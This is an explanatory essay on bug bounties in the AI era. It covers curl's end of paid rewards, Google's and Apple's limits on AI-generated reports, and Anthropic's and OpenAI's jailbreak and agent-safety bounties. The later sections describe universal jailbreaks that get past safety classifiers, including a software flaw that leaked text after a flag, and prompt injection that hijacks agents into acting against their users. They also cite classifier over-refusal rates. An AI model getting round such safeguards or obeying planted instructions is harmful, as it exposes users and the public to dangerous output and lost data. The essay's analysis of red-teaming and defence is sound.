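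Later that month, about ten new reports arrived each day for several days (Stenberg's weekly email of October 24, 2026). At 3.5 hours each, handling them would take more than four people working full time. In response, the project required hunters from October 26 to post flaws of low or medium severity on curl's public GitHub page, where anyone could help assess and fix them (Stenberg, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, 2026). High and critical flaws stayed private. In recent years, over 90 percent of submissions had quickly turned out to be below high severity.

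By November 21, curl had accepted code from over 200 people in 2026, more than in any earlier year. Stenberg credits part of this to the policy, because newcomers found work to do among the public reports (Stenberg's weekly email of November 21, 2026). But he now spends more of his time checking volunteers' code. The policy also lets attackers see minor flaws sooner. Stenberg accepts the risk because these flaws do limited harm, though AI can now help attackers turn a published fix into a working attack.

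On December 5 another 19 vulnerabilities were waiting for a release due four days later (Stenberg's weekly email of December 5, 2026). With the 45 that curl had published by mid-September and the 24 in October, that makes 88 for the year, while the bounty produced 87 in almost seven years. The comparison somewhat favors 2026, because the 88 include flaws that the project found with its own AI tools and a few that hunters reported while the bounty was still running.

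### Did ending the rewards work?

The curl project ended its rewards in January, at about the same time as AI tools improved, so its history can't show how much each change contributed to the recovery. Reports of real flaws rose from about one every six weeks to one a week. Better tools are the most likely reason, because ending the rewards could remove bad reports but could hardly increase the number of good ones.

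The number of reports that weren't vulnerabilities didn't fall either; by the table's figures, it rose from about three a week to six. But their content changed. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg wrote that made-up reports had practically disappeared since the spring. Perhaps the people who sent them stopped when the payments ended, or newer AI models invent fewer flaws, or both.

In 2025, curl's reports rose sharply, but according to HackerOne's numbers, other open-source projects that paid bounties on the platform, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, received about as many reports as before or slightly fewer. A bounty was therefore not enough to cause a flood of reports. Something else about curl must have mattered, perhaps its fame or its use of C, a language in which memory errors are common. But the comparison covers only the number of reports, and only the period before curl stopped paying,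 so a bounty might still be necessary for a flood of made-up reports.

In April 2026, Stenberg also asked other projects whether they were seeing more and better reports. People from more than 25 of them said yes, including Firefox, which was still paying for reports, and Ruby, which had been in HackerOne's comparison group. If quality improved at a project that kept its bounty, curl might have recovered without ending its own. Stenberg informally polled people who follow him online, so the responses can't show how common the improvement was.

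The experience of Google and Apple suggests that money does attract made-up reports. Both were still paying in 2026, and both complained of large numbers of false reports long after curl's had mostly stopped. But the companies may also count invalid reports differently from curl. Google's count included real coding mistakes that had little effect on security, and by that standard about 85 percent of curl's reports are invalid too.

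A better test would follow similar projects that stopped paying in different months. If the money attracts made-up reports, their number should fall at each project soon after its own rewards end, rather than at every project at once when a new AI model comes out.

### What happened when AI companies scanned curl

The share of outside reports that are confirmed depends on both the quality of the AI tools and the judgment of the people using them. Two scans by Anthropic's systems show the quality of the tools more clearly, because the findings went to curl in bulk.

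In May 2026 someone with access to Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that Mozilla had used on Firefox, ran it on curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent Stenberg the results. The second scan came from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that checks important open-source projects for free. On November 5 it sent an automated email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The last row of the table shows a typical hundred reports from outsiders in 2026.

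| | Claimed vulnerabilities | Real vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | No problem found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, May | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |
| Outside reports | 100 | 15 | 43 | 42 |

After the May scan, Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mostly marketing (*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, 2026). The only real vulnerability was of low severity, and the three false alarms described behaviour that curl's documentation already explains. But curl was an unusually hard target, because Stenberg's team had spent the previous eight to ten months working through findings from other AI tools, mainly AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security. That work had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes and probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities, so the easier flaws had already been fixed. According to AISLE (2026), which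 sells the tool, six more of its finds were published in June, including the oldest security flaw anyone has reported in curl. OSS Scanner found September's serious flaw, so the modest result in May understated what Anthropic's systems could do.

In the November scan, 41 of the 45 findings (91 percent) pointed to a real defect, but only five (11 percent) were vulnerabilities, all of low severity. The vulnerability rate would have been a little higher a few months earlier, before curl began to reject claims that were unlikely to affect any real user. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) judged that the reports were of high quality but labeled far too many bugs as vulnerabilities. One report had the problem backwards, and the change it proposed would have created the flaw it warned about.

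The tools, then, are much better at finding defects than at judging how much they matter. Judging that requires knowing what curl's documentation permits and how real programs use curl. Many of the flaws involve odd combinations of options that no user has ever tried. At 3.5 hours each, triaging the 45 findings would have taken about 158 hours, or four working weeks, to identify five minor vulnerabilities. curl also gained dozens of bug fixes, but Stenberg said he might withdraw from the service if the findings stayed so trivial. The service sent 25 more findings in the first week of December and rated them all low. The team put them aside until after the release.

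### Google closes its open-source program to product reports

Google's open-source bounty, which began in 2022, covers free software that the company publishes, such as the programming language Go. In March 2026 Google reported a surge of AI-written submissions. Some contained invented accounts of how an attacker could trigger a flaw. Others described real mistakes that could do little harm or were in code that never runs. Google began requiring stronger proof for some reports and stopped paying for certain flaws in its less important projects, according to Keverenge.

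The stricter rules didn't solve the problem. On October 1 Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in the products themselves, and said the vast majority of the automated submissions were invalid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. Google still takes reports about the supply chain, meaning ways to tamper with software before it reaches users. It may also accept some flaws that affect its cloud products through another program, and encourages hunters to use its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements.

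Google was still interested in AI searches, and one of its own AI systems had found more than 500 flaws in its websites. The company can choose where such a system looks and make it prove each finding before an engineer sees it, but it has much less control over what outsiders send. Even so, the developers of GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, say that Google is struggling with the number of flaws found with AI inside and outside the company, and that this is affecting how it handles Android fixes.

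### Apple limits reports from each researcher

Apple introduced its cap in June 2026, and the Financial Times made it public in August. According to IT之家's Chinese summary of that article, *因AI生成大量低质漏洞报告，苹果限制安全研究人员漏洞提交数量* (2026), Apple limits how many new reports a researcher can have open at once and imposes a 30-day cooling-off period. Researchers can apply for a higher limit at any time, which Apple says will ensure that critical flaws still reach its security team. Apple uses AI to help sort the reports, but a person still checks each one.

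The cap soon blocked a serious report. Bynario, a seven-person security company in Milan, said it had used ChatGPT to find more than 50 flaws in the latest version of macOS in three weeks. TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* valued one finding, a series of flaws that could give an attacker full control of a Mac, at $200,000. Apple's system had accepted five reports from Bynario in 2026 and then refused any more. By the time the story appeared, Apple had contacted the company and was reviewing its findings.

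If the cap is five reports every 30 days, a guess based on Bynario's experience, a company that had found 50 flaws would need about ten months to report them all. A cap should encourage researchers to send their most serious findings first, but they can't if they find the worst flaw after using up their allowance, as Bynario may have done. Apple could fix this by exempting any report that includes a working attack it can check automatically.

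### Remedies for made-up reports

Ending rewards is the simplest way to deter people who send worthless reports in the hope of money. curl could do without rewards because credit for finding a flaw in such widely used software is valuable in itself, especially to companies that sell AI security tools. A little-known project can't offer credit of that value. Google's 2024 reward increase suggests that professional hunters respond to money, so a program that stops paying may also lose people who would have found its worst flaws.

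Several people suggested to Stenberg that curl charge a fee for each report and return it if the report is valid. If *F* is the fee, *p* the chance that the report is valid and *R* the reward, a report that takes almost no time is worth sending only if

*p* > *F* / (*R* + *F*)

With a reward of $1,150, a $50 fee that is refunded for valid reports would deter anyone who thinks their chance of winning is below about 4 percent, and a $200 fee would deter anyone who thinks it is below about 15 percent. A skilled hunter whose reports are valid half the time would lose an average of only $25 per report to a $50 fee. But a fee deters people only if they know their chances are poor, and Stenberg believes that many senders of bad reports think they are helping. He also objected that international payments and disputes would make more work, and that a fee would keep out some people with real findings.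 If a project pays no rewards, volunteers would be risking their own money with no chance of a payment.

Reputation scores burden honest hunters less, but they are easy to evade. HackerOne lowers a user's score after an invalid report, and a user with no good record to protect can open a new account. A program could accept reports only from people with a good record, as private programs do. For curl, that would turn away most reporters, since most have never sent it anything before.

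Requiring proof works well against invented flaws, since nobody can demonstrate a crash that doesn't happen. Stenberg asks for a script that triggers the flaw and a short first paragraph written by a human. He reasons that people who can't explain a flaw in a few sentences don't understand it well enough to report it. Proving a flaw used to take hunters a lot of work, which also kept the number of reports down, but AI can now write the script in a prompt or two.

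### Remedies for real but minor reports

A script that reproduces a bug doesn't show that the bug is a security flaw. OSS Scanner's 45 findings came with such scripts, but 36 were ordinary bugs. Reports like these are now curl's main problem, and they are harder to deal with than false reports because each contains something true.

A cap on how much each person can send works best when a few people send a great deal. It would do little for a project whose reports come from hundreds of people, each sending one or two. curl has put a similar limit on proposed code changes, allowing each contributor only two open at a time.

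AI could also do the first round of triage. If 5 percent of reports are confirmed, a system that threw out 90 percent of bad reports and 5 percent of real ones would leave staff reading three reports for each real flaw instead of 20, but they would miss one real flaw in 20. Those error rates are invented and probably too optimistic for minor bugs. The scans of curl were bad at deciding whether a bug was a vulnerability, so AI triage should be better at spotting duplicates and testing proofs than at judging severity.

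Paying for patches, as Google does, moves more of the work to the bug hunter. curl runs about 200 automated checks on every proposed change, and its maintainers don't have to look at a change until it passes, but vulnerability reports have no such filter. However, the number of AI-assisted patches is also rising steeply, and Stenberg has found that some contributors don't seem to understand the code they send.

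Projects can also set a stricter standard for what counts as a vulnerability, as curl has done for low-severity flaws. But if curl refuses to give a real vulnerability a CVE identifier, the reporter can appeal and another body may issue one, so curl's users would still hear about it.

The remaining option is to pay more people to read reports. The $100,000 that curl's hunters earned would buy about 1,300 hours of triage at $75 an hour, enough for about 380 reports. In 2019 it made sense to spend that money on hunters, because few people were looking for flaws in curl and the team could easily read their reports. By 2026 AI had made searching easy, and the maintainers' time was the scarcer resource. Stenberg has asked the companies that use curl to fund more developers, but he doesn't expect much to change.

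## Anthropic's jailbreak bounties: what a search that finds nothing shows

The flaws in curl are mistakes in code, but AI models also have another kind of flaw. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as for help making a chemical weapon, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. Since 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks in systems it was about to release. Some of these searches found no completely successful jailbreak, which is good news only if the searchers could have found one had it existed.

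### Why Anthropic pays for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 86 percent of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though the model had been trained to refuse harmful requests. The company therefore added safety classifiers, separate AI systems that screen what users send and what the model writes, and block prohibited material. Anthropic wrote rules about which content to allow (a recipe for mustard, but not for mustard gas), had Claude generate many example conversations from the rules, and trained the classifiers on those conversations. With the classifiers, 4.4 percent of the attempts succeeded.

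Anthropic doesn't pay for each of those successes. It assumes that someone without expertise who wanted to build a weapon would need dozens of detailed, correct answers over weeks or months, and couldn't tell which answers were wrong. One prohibited answer would help such a person little, but a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all prohibited requests in a field, would supply the answers they need.

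*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a project of 50 steps. It assumes that a person completes a step 95 percent of the time with an unrestricted model's full help and 50 percent of the time with half as much detail. With full help at every step, the chance of finishing is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent. If a jailbreak gives full help on 60 percent of steps and half the detail on the rest, the average chance per step drops to 77 percent, and the chance of finishing to about 2 in a million.

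The model is exaggerated, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, because a real person who got a step wrong could ask again. Anthropic also says its protection is weaker against harms that need only a little guidance. But paying only for broad jailbreaks is also practical, because it is easy to get a chatbot to produce one answer it shouldn't, and a program that paid for every such answer would probably have ended up like curl's.

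### The prototype test

In August 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of an unreleased safeguard system. HackerOne helped run the program. About 800 people applied, an older Claude model graded their applications for skill, effort and ethics, and Anthropic invited 405 people. Sharma and colleagues count 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

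Participants got a description of the system and ten prohibited questions. An answer passed if it had at least half the detail that an unrestricted version of the model gave, and the reward rose with the number of answers that passed. For most of the program, participants could resubmit a report once after learning which answers had passed.

Over two months the participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task. The plausible range is about 3,200 to 7,400, which is why Anthropic usually says "over 3,000". The participants sent 113 reports. Nine contained answers to more than six of the ten questions, and none contained answers to all ten. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unrestricted model gave, no report met that standard on more than five questions. Anthropic paid $95,000, almost all of it for partial results.

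These reports were much easier to check than curl's. Participants had to send the identifiers of their messages, so Anthropic could look up the original exchange and regrade it, and nobody could earn money by inventing a jailbreak.

But the grading was crude. Claude compared each answer with a checklist of details from the unrestricted model's answers, and many answers that scored well would have been of little practical help. The result also depended on which questions Anthropic chose, since more than 30 reports contained an answer to the easiest one and only four contained an answer to the hardest. Even people find it difficult to judge how much a jailbreak matters, and in mid-2026 that difficulty led to a dispute over Claude Fable 5.

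One reported jailbreak did seem to get every question answered. Anthropic traced it to a mistake in the software around the classifiers. After a classifier flagged an answer, the software kept sending up to about a paragraph more of the model's text. Sharma and colleagues left this jailbreak out of their results because the classifier had worked. An attacker wouldn't care which part had failed, and Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) accepts that jailbreaks caused by such mistakes are legitimate vulnerabilities. So the count of zero applies only to the classifiers, not to the whole system participants were attacking.

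### The public demonstration

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by classifiers. Participants had to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons in order, and they saw immediately whether an automatic grader had passed each answer. After two days, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

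Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but then four entrants did, one of them a team of two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak and that another came close. The other two had used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

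If the demonstration had lasted five days instead of seven, Anthropic would have had a second search that found nothing.

In some ways attackers had it easier in the demonstration than they would in real life. A real attacker has no grader and would have to follow the instructions the model gave to learn whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal service it could investigate users the classifiers kept blocking and update the system. But a real attacker can take longer than a week.

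### What zero out of 183 rules out

Suppose that each participant in the prototype test had the same chance *p* of finding a universal jailbreak, and that each worked independently. The chance that all of them failed is then

(1 − *p*)¹⁸³

This equals 5 percent when *p* is about 1.6 percent. At any higher success rate, the test would have had more than a 95 percent chance of producing at least one success, so 1.6 percent is the 95 percent upper bound. A shortcut called the rule of three gives almost the same answer. It puts the bound after *n* failures and no successes at about 3/*n*, here 3/183. Counting the report that exploited the software mistake as a success raises the bound to about 2.6 percent.

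In the public demonstration, four of 339 participants, or about 1.2 percent, passed every level. If that had been the true rate in the prototype test, there would have been about an 11 percent chance that all 183 participants failed. If we count only the one clearly universal jailbreak, the rate is 0.3 percent and the chance rises to 58 percent. The two results are therefore compatible, but they measure different things because the systems, questions and standard for success all differed. The prototype was also so strict that it would have refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude website.

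Anthropic describes the figure of 339 as the number of people who got past the classifiers on the first question. That number leaves out anyone who tried and never passed that question, so the success rate among everyone who tried was lower than 1.2 percent.

A universal jailbreak is dangerous as soon as one person finds it and publishes it, so a success rate below 1.6 percent can still be too high. Suppose one person in 1,000 could find one. A test with 183 people would have an 83 percent chance of finding none. If 10,000 similar people tried after release, about ten would succeed.

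### Skill, time and pay matter more than headcount

The calculation assumes that each participant succeeds or fails independently of the others. But jailbreakers read the same forums and start from the same published methods, so when one fails, others are more likely to fail too. If the 183 people had only 20 distinct approaches among them, the upper bound would be 14 percent.

The bound also treats the 183 participants as a sample from a fixed population, but no such population exists. Anthropic chose them from people who had applied, and who applied depended on the reward and the publicity. Real attackers might include people who would never apply. The bound also averages over very different levels of skill. If ten of the 183 were experts and the rest had almost no chance, the test shows little except that ten experts failed, and ten failures can't rule out a success rate of 26 percent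 among experts.

The time each participant spends matters as much. Anthropic estimates that the four winners of the public demonstration needed at least 33 hours each and 50 on average. The average active participant spent about 26 hours in the prototype test and about 11 in the demonstration, so most probably spent far less time than the winners needed.

Hours are therefore a better unit than people. By the rule of three, no successes in 4,720 hours means a rate of at most one per 1,570 hours. The demonstration produced four full passes in 3,700 hours, or one per 925. At that rate, the prototype test should have produced about five, and the chance of none was 0.6 percent. So the prototype was probably harder to beat than the demonstration system, which the headcounts were too weak to show. But if only the clearly universal jailbreak counts, the hours don't show a difference either. An hour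 of an expert's effort also tests a system more than an hour of a beginner's.

Even so, Anthropic could estimate from its own logs how long people had searched, which the owner of a software bounty that receives few or no reports usually doesn't know.

The pay was modest for work this hard. The prototype test paid about $20 per hour of effort and the demonstration about $15. In its safeguards report, Anthropic calculated that a later top reward of $26,000 would pay a skilled person $520 an hour, assuming 50 hours of work. That figure also assumes the person is sure to succeed. At a 10 percent chance of success, the expected pay is $52 an hour. Like Google's professional hunters before 2024, some of the best jailbreakers may have had better-paid work. Participants also had little reason to keep improving a jailbreak once its answers had half the required detail, so Sharma and colleagues think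 participants might have found stronger attacks if they had been paid enough.

### A null result that did not hold

Anthropic raised the top reward to $25,000 in May 2025 for an updated version of the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The program was again by invitation and ended on May 18 (Anthropic, 2025). Four days later its participants moved to a new program that tested the classifiers on Claude Opus 4. In its safeguards report that month, Anthropic said the bounty and other testing had found several working jailbreaks, most of which produced much poorer answers than an unguarded model.

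*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of the classifiers that outsiders attacked for top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. It counts a jailbreak as high-risk if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight prohibited questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. In the table, a universal jailbreak does so for all eight. The oldest version guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its results probably include those of the May 2025 program.

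| Version | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for the user's messages and the model's answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious chats to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| The 2026 system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The 2026 system had the lowest rate of high-risk jailbreaks, after an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, but the test was too small to show that it was the strongest. Attackers found a universal jailbreak in the oldest version about once in 174,000 attempts. If the 2026 system had been no better than the oldest, 198,000 attempts would still have produced no universal jailbreak about 32 percent of the time, and at most one high-risk jailbreak about 12 percent of the time. These figures overstate the strength of the test's evidence,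 because they treat attempts as independent when one person may send thousands of variations on the same idea.

The statistical case for improvement is stronger for the third version. At the oldest version's rate, 569,000 attempts should have produced about three universal jailbreaks, and the chance of finding none was only 4 percent. Many scientists would accept that as evidence of improvement, and the third version may well have been better. But experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues mention this in a footnote without naming the experts, though they thank British and American government testers and the research group FAR.AI for attacking various versions.

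The bounty had tested whether its participants could break the system for the money on offer, and they couldn't. The experts had more skill or better tools, and perhaps different motives. No number of further attempts by the same participants would have shown whether people like these experts could succeed. To find out, a company has to hire them or pay enough to attract them.

A model opened by a universal jailbreak can still be less useful to an attacker than an unguarded one. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks that lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 74 percent to 49 percent with one and 32 percent with the other. Anthropic also ran a trial in which 24 people without biology experience tried to plan a prohibited biological project. Those who used a jailbroken, guarded model did no better than those who had only the internet, while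 those with an unguarded model did significantly better. But each group had only eight people, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbreak. Anthropic also warns against assuming that other jailbreaks would degrade the model's answers as much.

### Why retraining a classifier differs from patching software

A software patch usually removes one flaw. If a website doesn't check who owns an account, an engineer adds the check, the bug hunter's attack stops working, and honest users notice nothing.

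A classifier scores each conversation and blocks those above a threshold. A jailbreak is a way of writing a prohibited conversation so that it scores below the threshold. Anthropic can't fix this by adding a missing check. It can lower the threshold, which also blocks more harmless conversations, or retrain the classifier on the jailbreak and many machine-written variations of it. Retraining changes the scores of everything similar, including legitimate questions.

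Anthropic measured both effects using about 16,000 prompts from the prototype test. It retrained a classifier on variations of the earlier half and tested it on the later half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent, but the share of harmless graduate-level biology questions that the classifier blocked rose from 17.9 percent to 21.5 percent. Anthropic thinks it could reverse much of this increase by training on more examples of harmless advanced biology.

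Retraining a classifier has some advantages over patching software. It stopped attacks that the classifier had not seen in training, whereas a patch for one flaw seldom fixes another. It was also fast, taking 30 to 40 minutes plus another hour or two for testing, although putting the new classifier into service could take days. Unlike a browser patch, a new classifier doesn't require users to install anything.

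But the improvement is less complete than a patch. At a success rate of 0.53 percent, someone who kept trying independent attacks would need about 190 attempts on average to get through, up from nine. The later attacks in the experiment were also aimed at the old classifier, and people attacking the new one would adapt. Retraining may even make a classifier weaker against an old type of attack, so Sharma and colleagues recommend testing each new version for such regressions.

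Wrongful refusals are the main drawback of a strict classifier, and Anthropic has greatly reduced them. The table gives the published figures across all users of each system, along with the extra computing each system requires.

| System | Ordinary traffic refused | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype that the 183 participants attacked | about 44% | not published |
| Improved version, early 2025 | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 23.7% |
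| The 2026 system | 0.05% | about 1% |

The prototype's success is weak evidence that a product people would use could resist attacks, because a system that refuses nearly half of all requests will block most attacks too. The improved version refused far fewer requests, but Sharma and colleagues tested it with automated attacks, not with the participants who had attacked the prototype.

Anthropic reports an 87 percent drop for the 2026 system, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent. Cunningham and colleagues found that the oldest version in their comparison refused 0.073 percent of traffic and the third refused 0.036 percent, so the 2026 system refused slightly more than the third. Its main advantage over the third version was that it cost about an eighth as much.

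Refusals also affect some users more than others, which averages over all users don't show. The improved version of early 2025 blocked an additional 3.4 percent of chemistry conversations, about nine times the overall increase. It wrongly blocked 26 percent of a set of graduate-level chemistry questions, but 1.5 percent of easier ones. A refusal rate of one in 2,000 is negligible for most people, but a chemist may find a classifier updated in response to the latest jailbreak noticeably worse than the one before.

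New jailbreaks keep appearing, and in its safeguards report Anthropic expects highly effective universal ones to be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten. That fraction depends on how often a new one appears and how long it lasts. If one became public every 20 days and Anthropic took two days to notice it and retrain, the fraction would be one day in ten. A bounty can lower the fraction if outsiders find jailbreaks before they become public. Since May 2025, Anthropic has also accepted reports of jailbreaks that people spot on social media and other public forums.

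## OpenAI's bounties: deciding which model flaws count

Anthropic's jailbreak bounties paid for one kind of flaw. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has three programs for different kinds. One pays for conventional vulnerabilities in its software, one for ways to turn its products against their users or the company, and one for jailbreaks in biology. Much of what can go wrong with a chatbot falls outside all three.

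### The security program and what models write

OpenAI launched its security program in April 2023 with rewards from $200 to $20,000 (OpenAI, 2023). The program pays for flaws such as exposed API keys, the passwords that customers' software uses to reach OpenAI's models. It doesn't pay for reports about what a model writes, unless the output has a security effect that staff can verify. OpenAI explained in the original rules that model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*. Fixing them often takes a lot of research, so the company asked people to report them on a separate form.

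Companies that mention AI flaws in their reporting policies usually draw the line in a similar place. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products, and only 18 percent mentioned AI flaws. Flaws defined by their result, such as access to another customer's data, were in scope in 29 of 32 mentions. Jailbreaks were in scope in only three of 11 mentions, and hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) in one of seven.

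OpenAI's reason is good for most jailbreaks, because retraining fixes flaws less precisely than a software patch does. The reason is weaker for the most dangerous jailbreaks, and OpenAI later made an exception for some of those.

Meanwhile OpenAI increased its rewards for conventional flaws. It raised the top reward to $100,000 in March 2025, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*. In November 2026 OpenAI more than quadrupled, on average, the midpoints of its usual reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn $30,000, and an exceptional one $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses for a good report and loyalty to the program (Pogorelec, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, 2026).

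OpenAI also applied the new rates to reports it had not yet paid for, and made up the difference on rewards from the previous 30 days. This is sensible, because a hunter who expects an increase might otherwise delay reporting a flaw until then.

### Agents that act against their users

Security flaws are harder to distinguish from bad model behaviour in agents, AI systems that take actions for a user, such as browsing websites or sending email. An agent may follow instructions that an attacker has planted in text it reads, which security researchers call prompt injection. The attacker can then obtain the user's data without breaking into OpenAI's servers.

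OpenAI (2026) opened its Safety Bug Bounty on March 25, 2026, for harmful flaws that don't meet its definition of a vulnerability. The program covers planted text that hijacks a user's agent, and agents that take prohibited actions on OpenAI's own website at scale. It accepts reports of other harmful agent actions if the hunter can show that the harm is plausible and material. It also covers model outputs that reveal OpenAI's proprietary information about reasoning, and ways to get around its account controls, such as evading a ban.

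Jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI's examples are a model that uses rude language or repeats information that anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI may still pay for a flaw outside its list if the flaw leads directly to user harm and has a specific remedy.

OpenAI decides how much to pay for a report, up to $7,500 if the flaw is severe and consistently reproducible and the report recommends clear steps to fix it, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. In the rules, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, OpenAI says it wants to pay for bug fixes and can't reward "requests for general product improvements".

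OpenAI has therefore kept its 2023 requirement that a flaw be fixable, and now expects the hunter to help show that it is. This requirement works for flaws in the software around a model. For example, if an agent sends email without asking the user, a hunter can suggest a confirmation step. The requirement works badly for the model's general tendencies, such as misreading vague instructions, because a hunter can't see how OpenAI trained the model and may have no specific fix to suggest.

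The reward may also be too low. A hunter with a 10 percent chance of finding a $30,000 security flaw can expect $3,000 on average, and would need a 40 percent chance of finding a $7,500 safety flaw to expect as much. OpenAI sometimes moves reports from one program to the other, so a hunter can't be sure which rates will apply. By contrast, Piao and colleagues found 13 companies with separate rates for AI flaws, nine of which paid more for them than for most conventional flaws of similar severity.

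### What the 50 percent rule excludes

An attack on conventional software usually works the same way every time, so staff can confirm it by repeating the hunter's steps once. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same input can lead to a harmless action on one run and a harmful one on the next. OpenAI therefore requires a hijack to work at least 50 percent of the time. It gives no figure for other flaws but requires them to be consistently reproducible.

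The table shows why a company would want such a rule. The second column gives how many runs staff need for a 95 percent chance of seeing the flaw at least once. After a fix, they need the same number of runs without the flaw to be reasonably sure that it no longer occurs at its old rate.

| How often the flaw occurs | Runs needed | Occurrences in a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 | 500,000 |
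| 1 in 10 | 29 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 100 |

Suppose that once in 10,000 runs an agent deletes a folder that its user wanted to keep. That is 5,000 times less often than the 50 percent rule requires, so the flaw would not count as consistently reproducible. But if people use the agent a million times, it will delete about 100 folders. If each run cost 10 cents (an invented figure), staff would spend about $3,000 to be reasonably sure of seeing the flaw once and another $3,000 to test a fix. That total is a lot to spend on a minor nuisance but very little to spend on a flaw that destroys people's work, so a single threshold for every level of harm is a poor rule.

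The threshold also excludes attacks that would cost little to check. Staff need about 29 runs to confirm a hijack that works one time in ten, and an attacker who reaches 1,000 agents with it would hijack about 100. OpenAI could lower its threshold to 10 percent, or even 1 percent, without making the tests expensive.

There are two arguments for a high threshold. It deters people from sending in every odd result they see, which matters because staff have to read each report before they run any test. It also gives hunters a reason to keep working on an attack that succeeds only occasionally, and OpenAI may learn more from the stronger version.

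Luck will affect whether attacks close to the threshold qualify. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify the number of runs. If staff ran each attack 20 times and required ten successes, an attack that really worked 60 percent of the time would fail the test about one time in eight, and one that worked 40 percent of the time would pass about one time in four.

A bounty may be a poor way to find rare accidents. OpenAI's customers run its agents far more often than any bounty hunter could, so its own logs are the best place to look for a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs, provided its monitoring can recognise one. Outsiders could still help by reporting failures they happen to see. Anthropic checked reported jailbreaks by looking up the original messages, and a company could check a report of a deleted folder the same way, without having to reproduce the failure. But such a program would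 partly reward luck, since the people who used the agent most would see the most failures.

### The biology program

OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public programs but has paid for some privately since 2025. Like Anthropic, it looks for universal jailbreaks that would help someone make a weapon. It has changed the terms several times.

| Announced | Product | Questions | Reward for a universal jailbreak |
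|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 10, biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 10, biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 5, biology | $25,000 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 and later models | not stated | $50,000 |

The first version, OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), offered $25,000 to the first person to get all ten questions answered with a single prompt in a new conversation, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept those rewards but required that the prompt not trigger OpenAI's moderation. Excluding prompts that trigger moderation makes sense if someone acts on the flags quickly enough to stop a real attacker.

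A fixed list of questions makes success easy to check, so hunters can't earn the full reward by exaggerating a minor jailbreak, as many of curl's reporters tried to do with minor bugs. But hunters then have no reason to look for jailbreaks that work only on other subjects, such as chemistry, which had disappeared from the description by April 2026.

The rules for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) were narrower in two other ways. They covered the model only in Codex Desktop, the app for OpenAI's coding agent, so a jailbreak that worked only in ChatGPT would not have qualified. They also dropped the $10,000 prize for jailbreaks that used several prompts, so those entrants could receive only a smaller, discretionary award. A real attacker wouldn't care how many prompts a jailbreak took, and two of the winners in Anthropic's public demonstration had needed several.

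Halving the number of questions probably made the challenge easier. If a jailbreak had an 80 percent chance of working on each question, independently of the others, it would work on all ten questions 11 percent of the time and on all five 33 percent of the time. This assumes that the questions stayed equally hard, which outsiders can't check because OpenAI keeps them secret.

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the contest into a standing private program with rolling applications and doubled the reward. A standing program suits a company that releases several models a year because the same vetted people can test each new one. The higher reward should also attract more skilled hunters.

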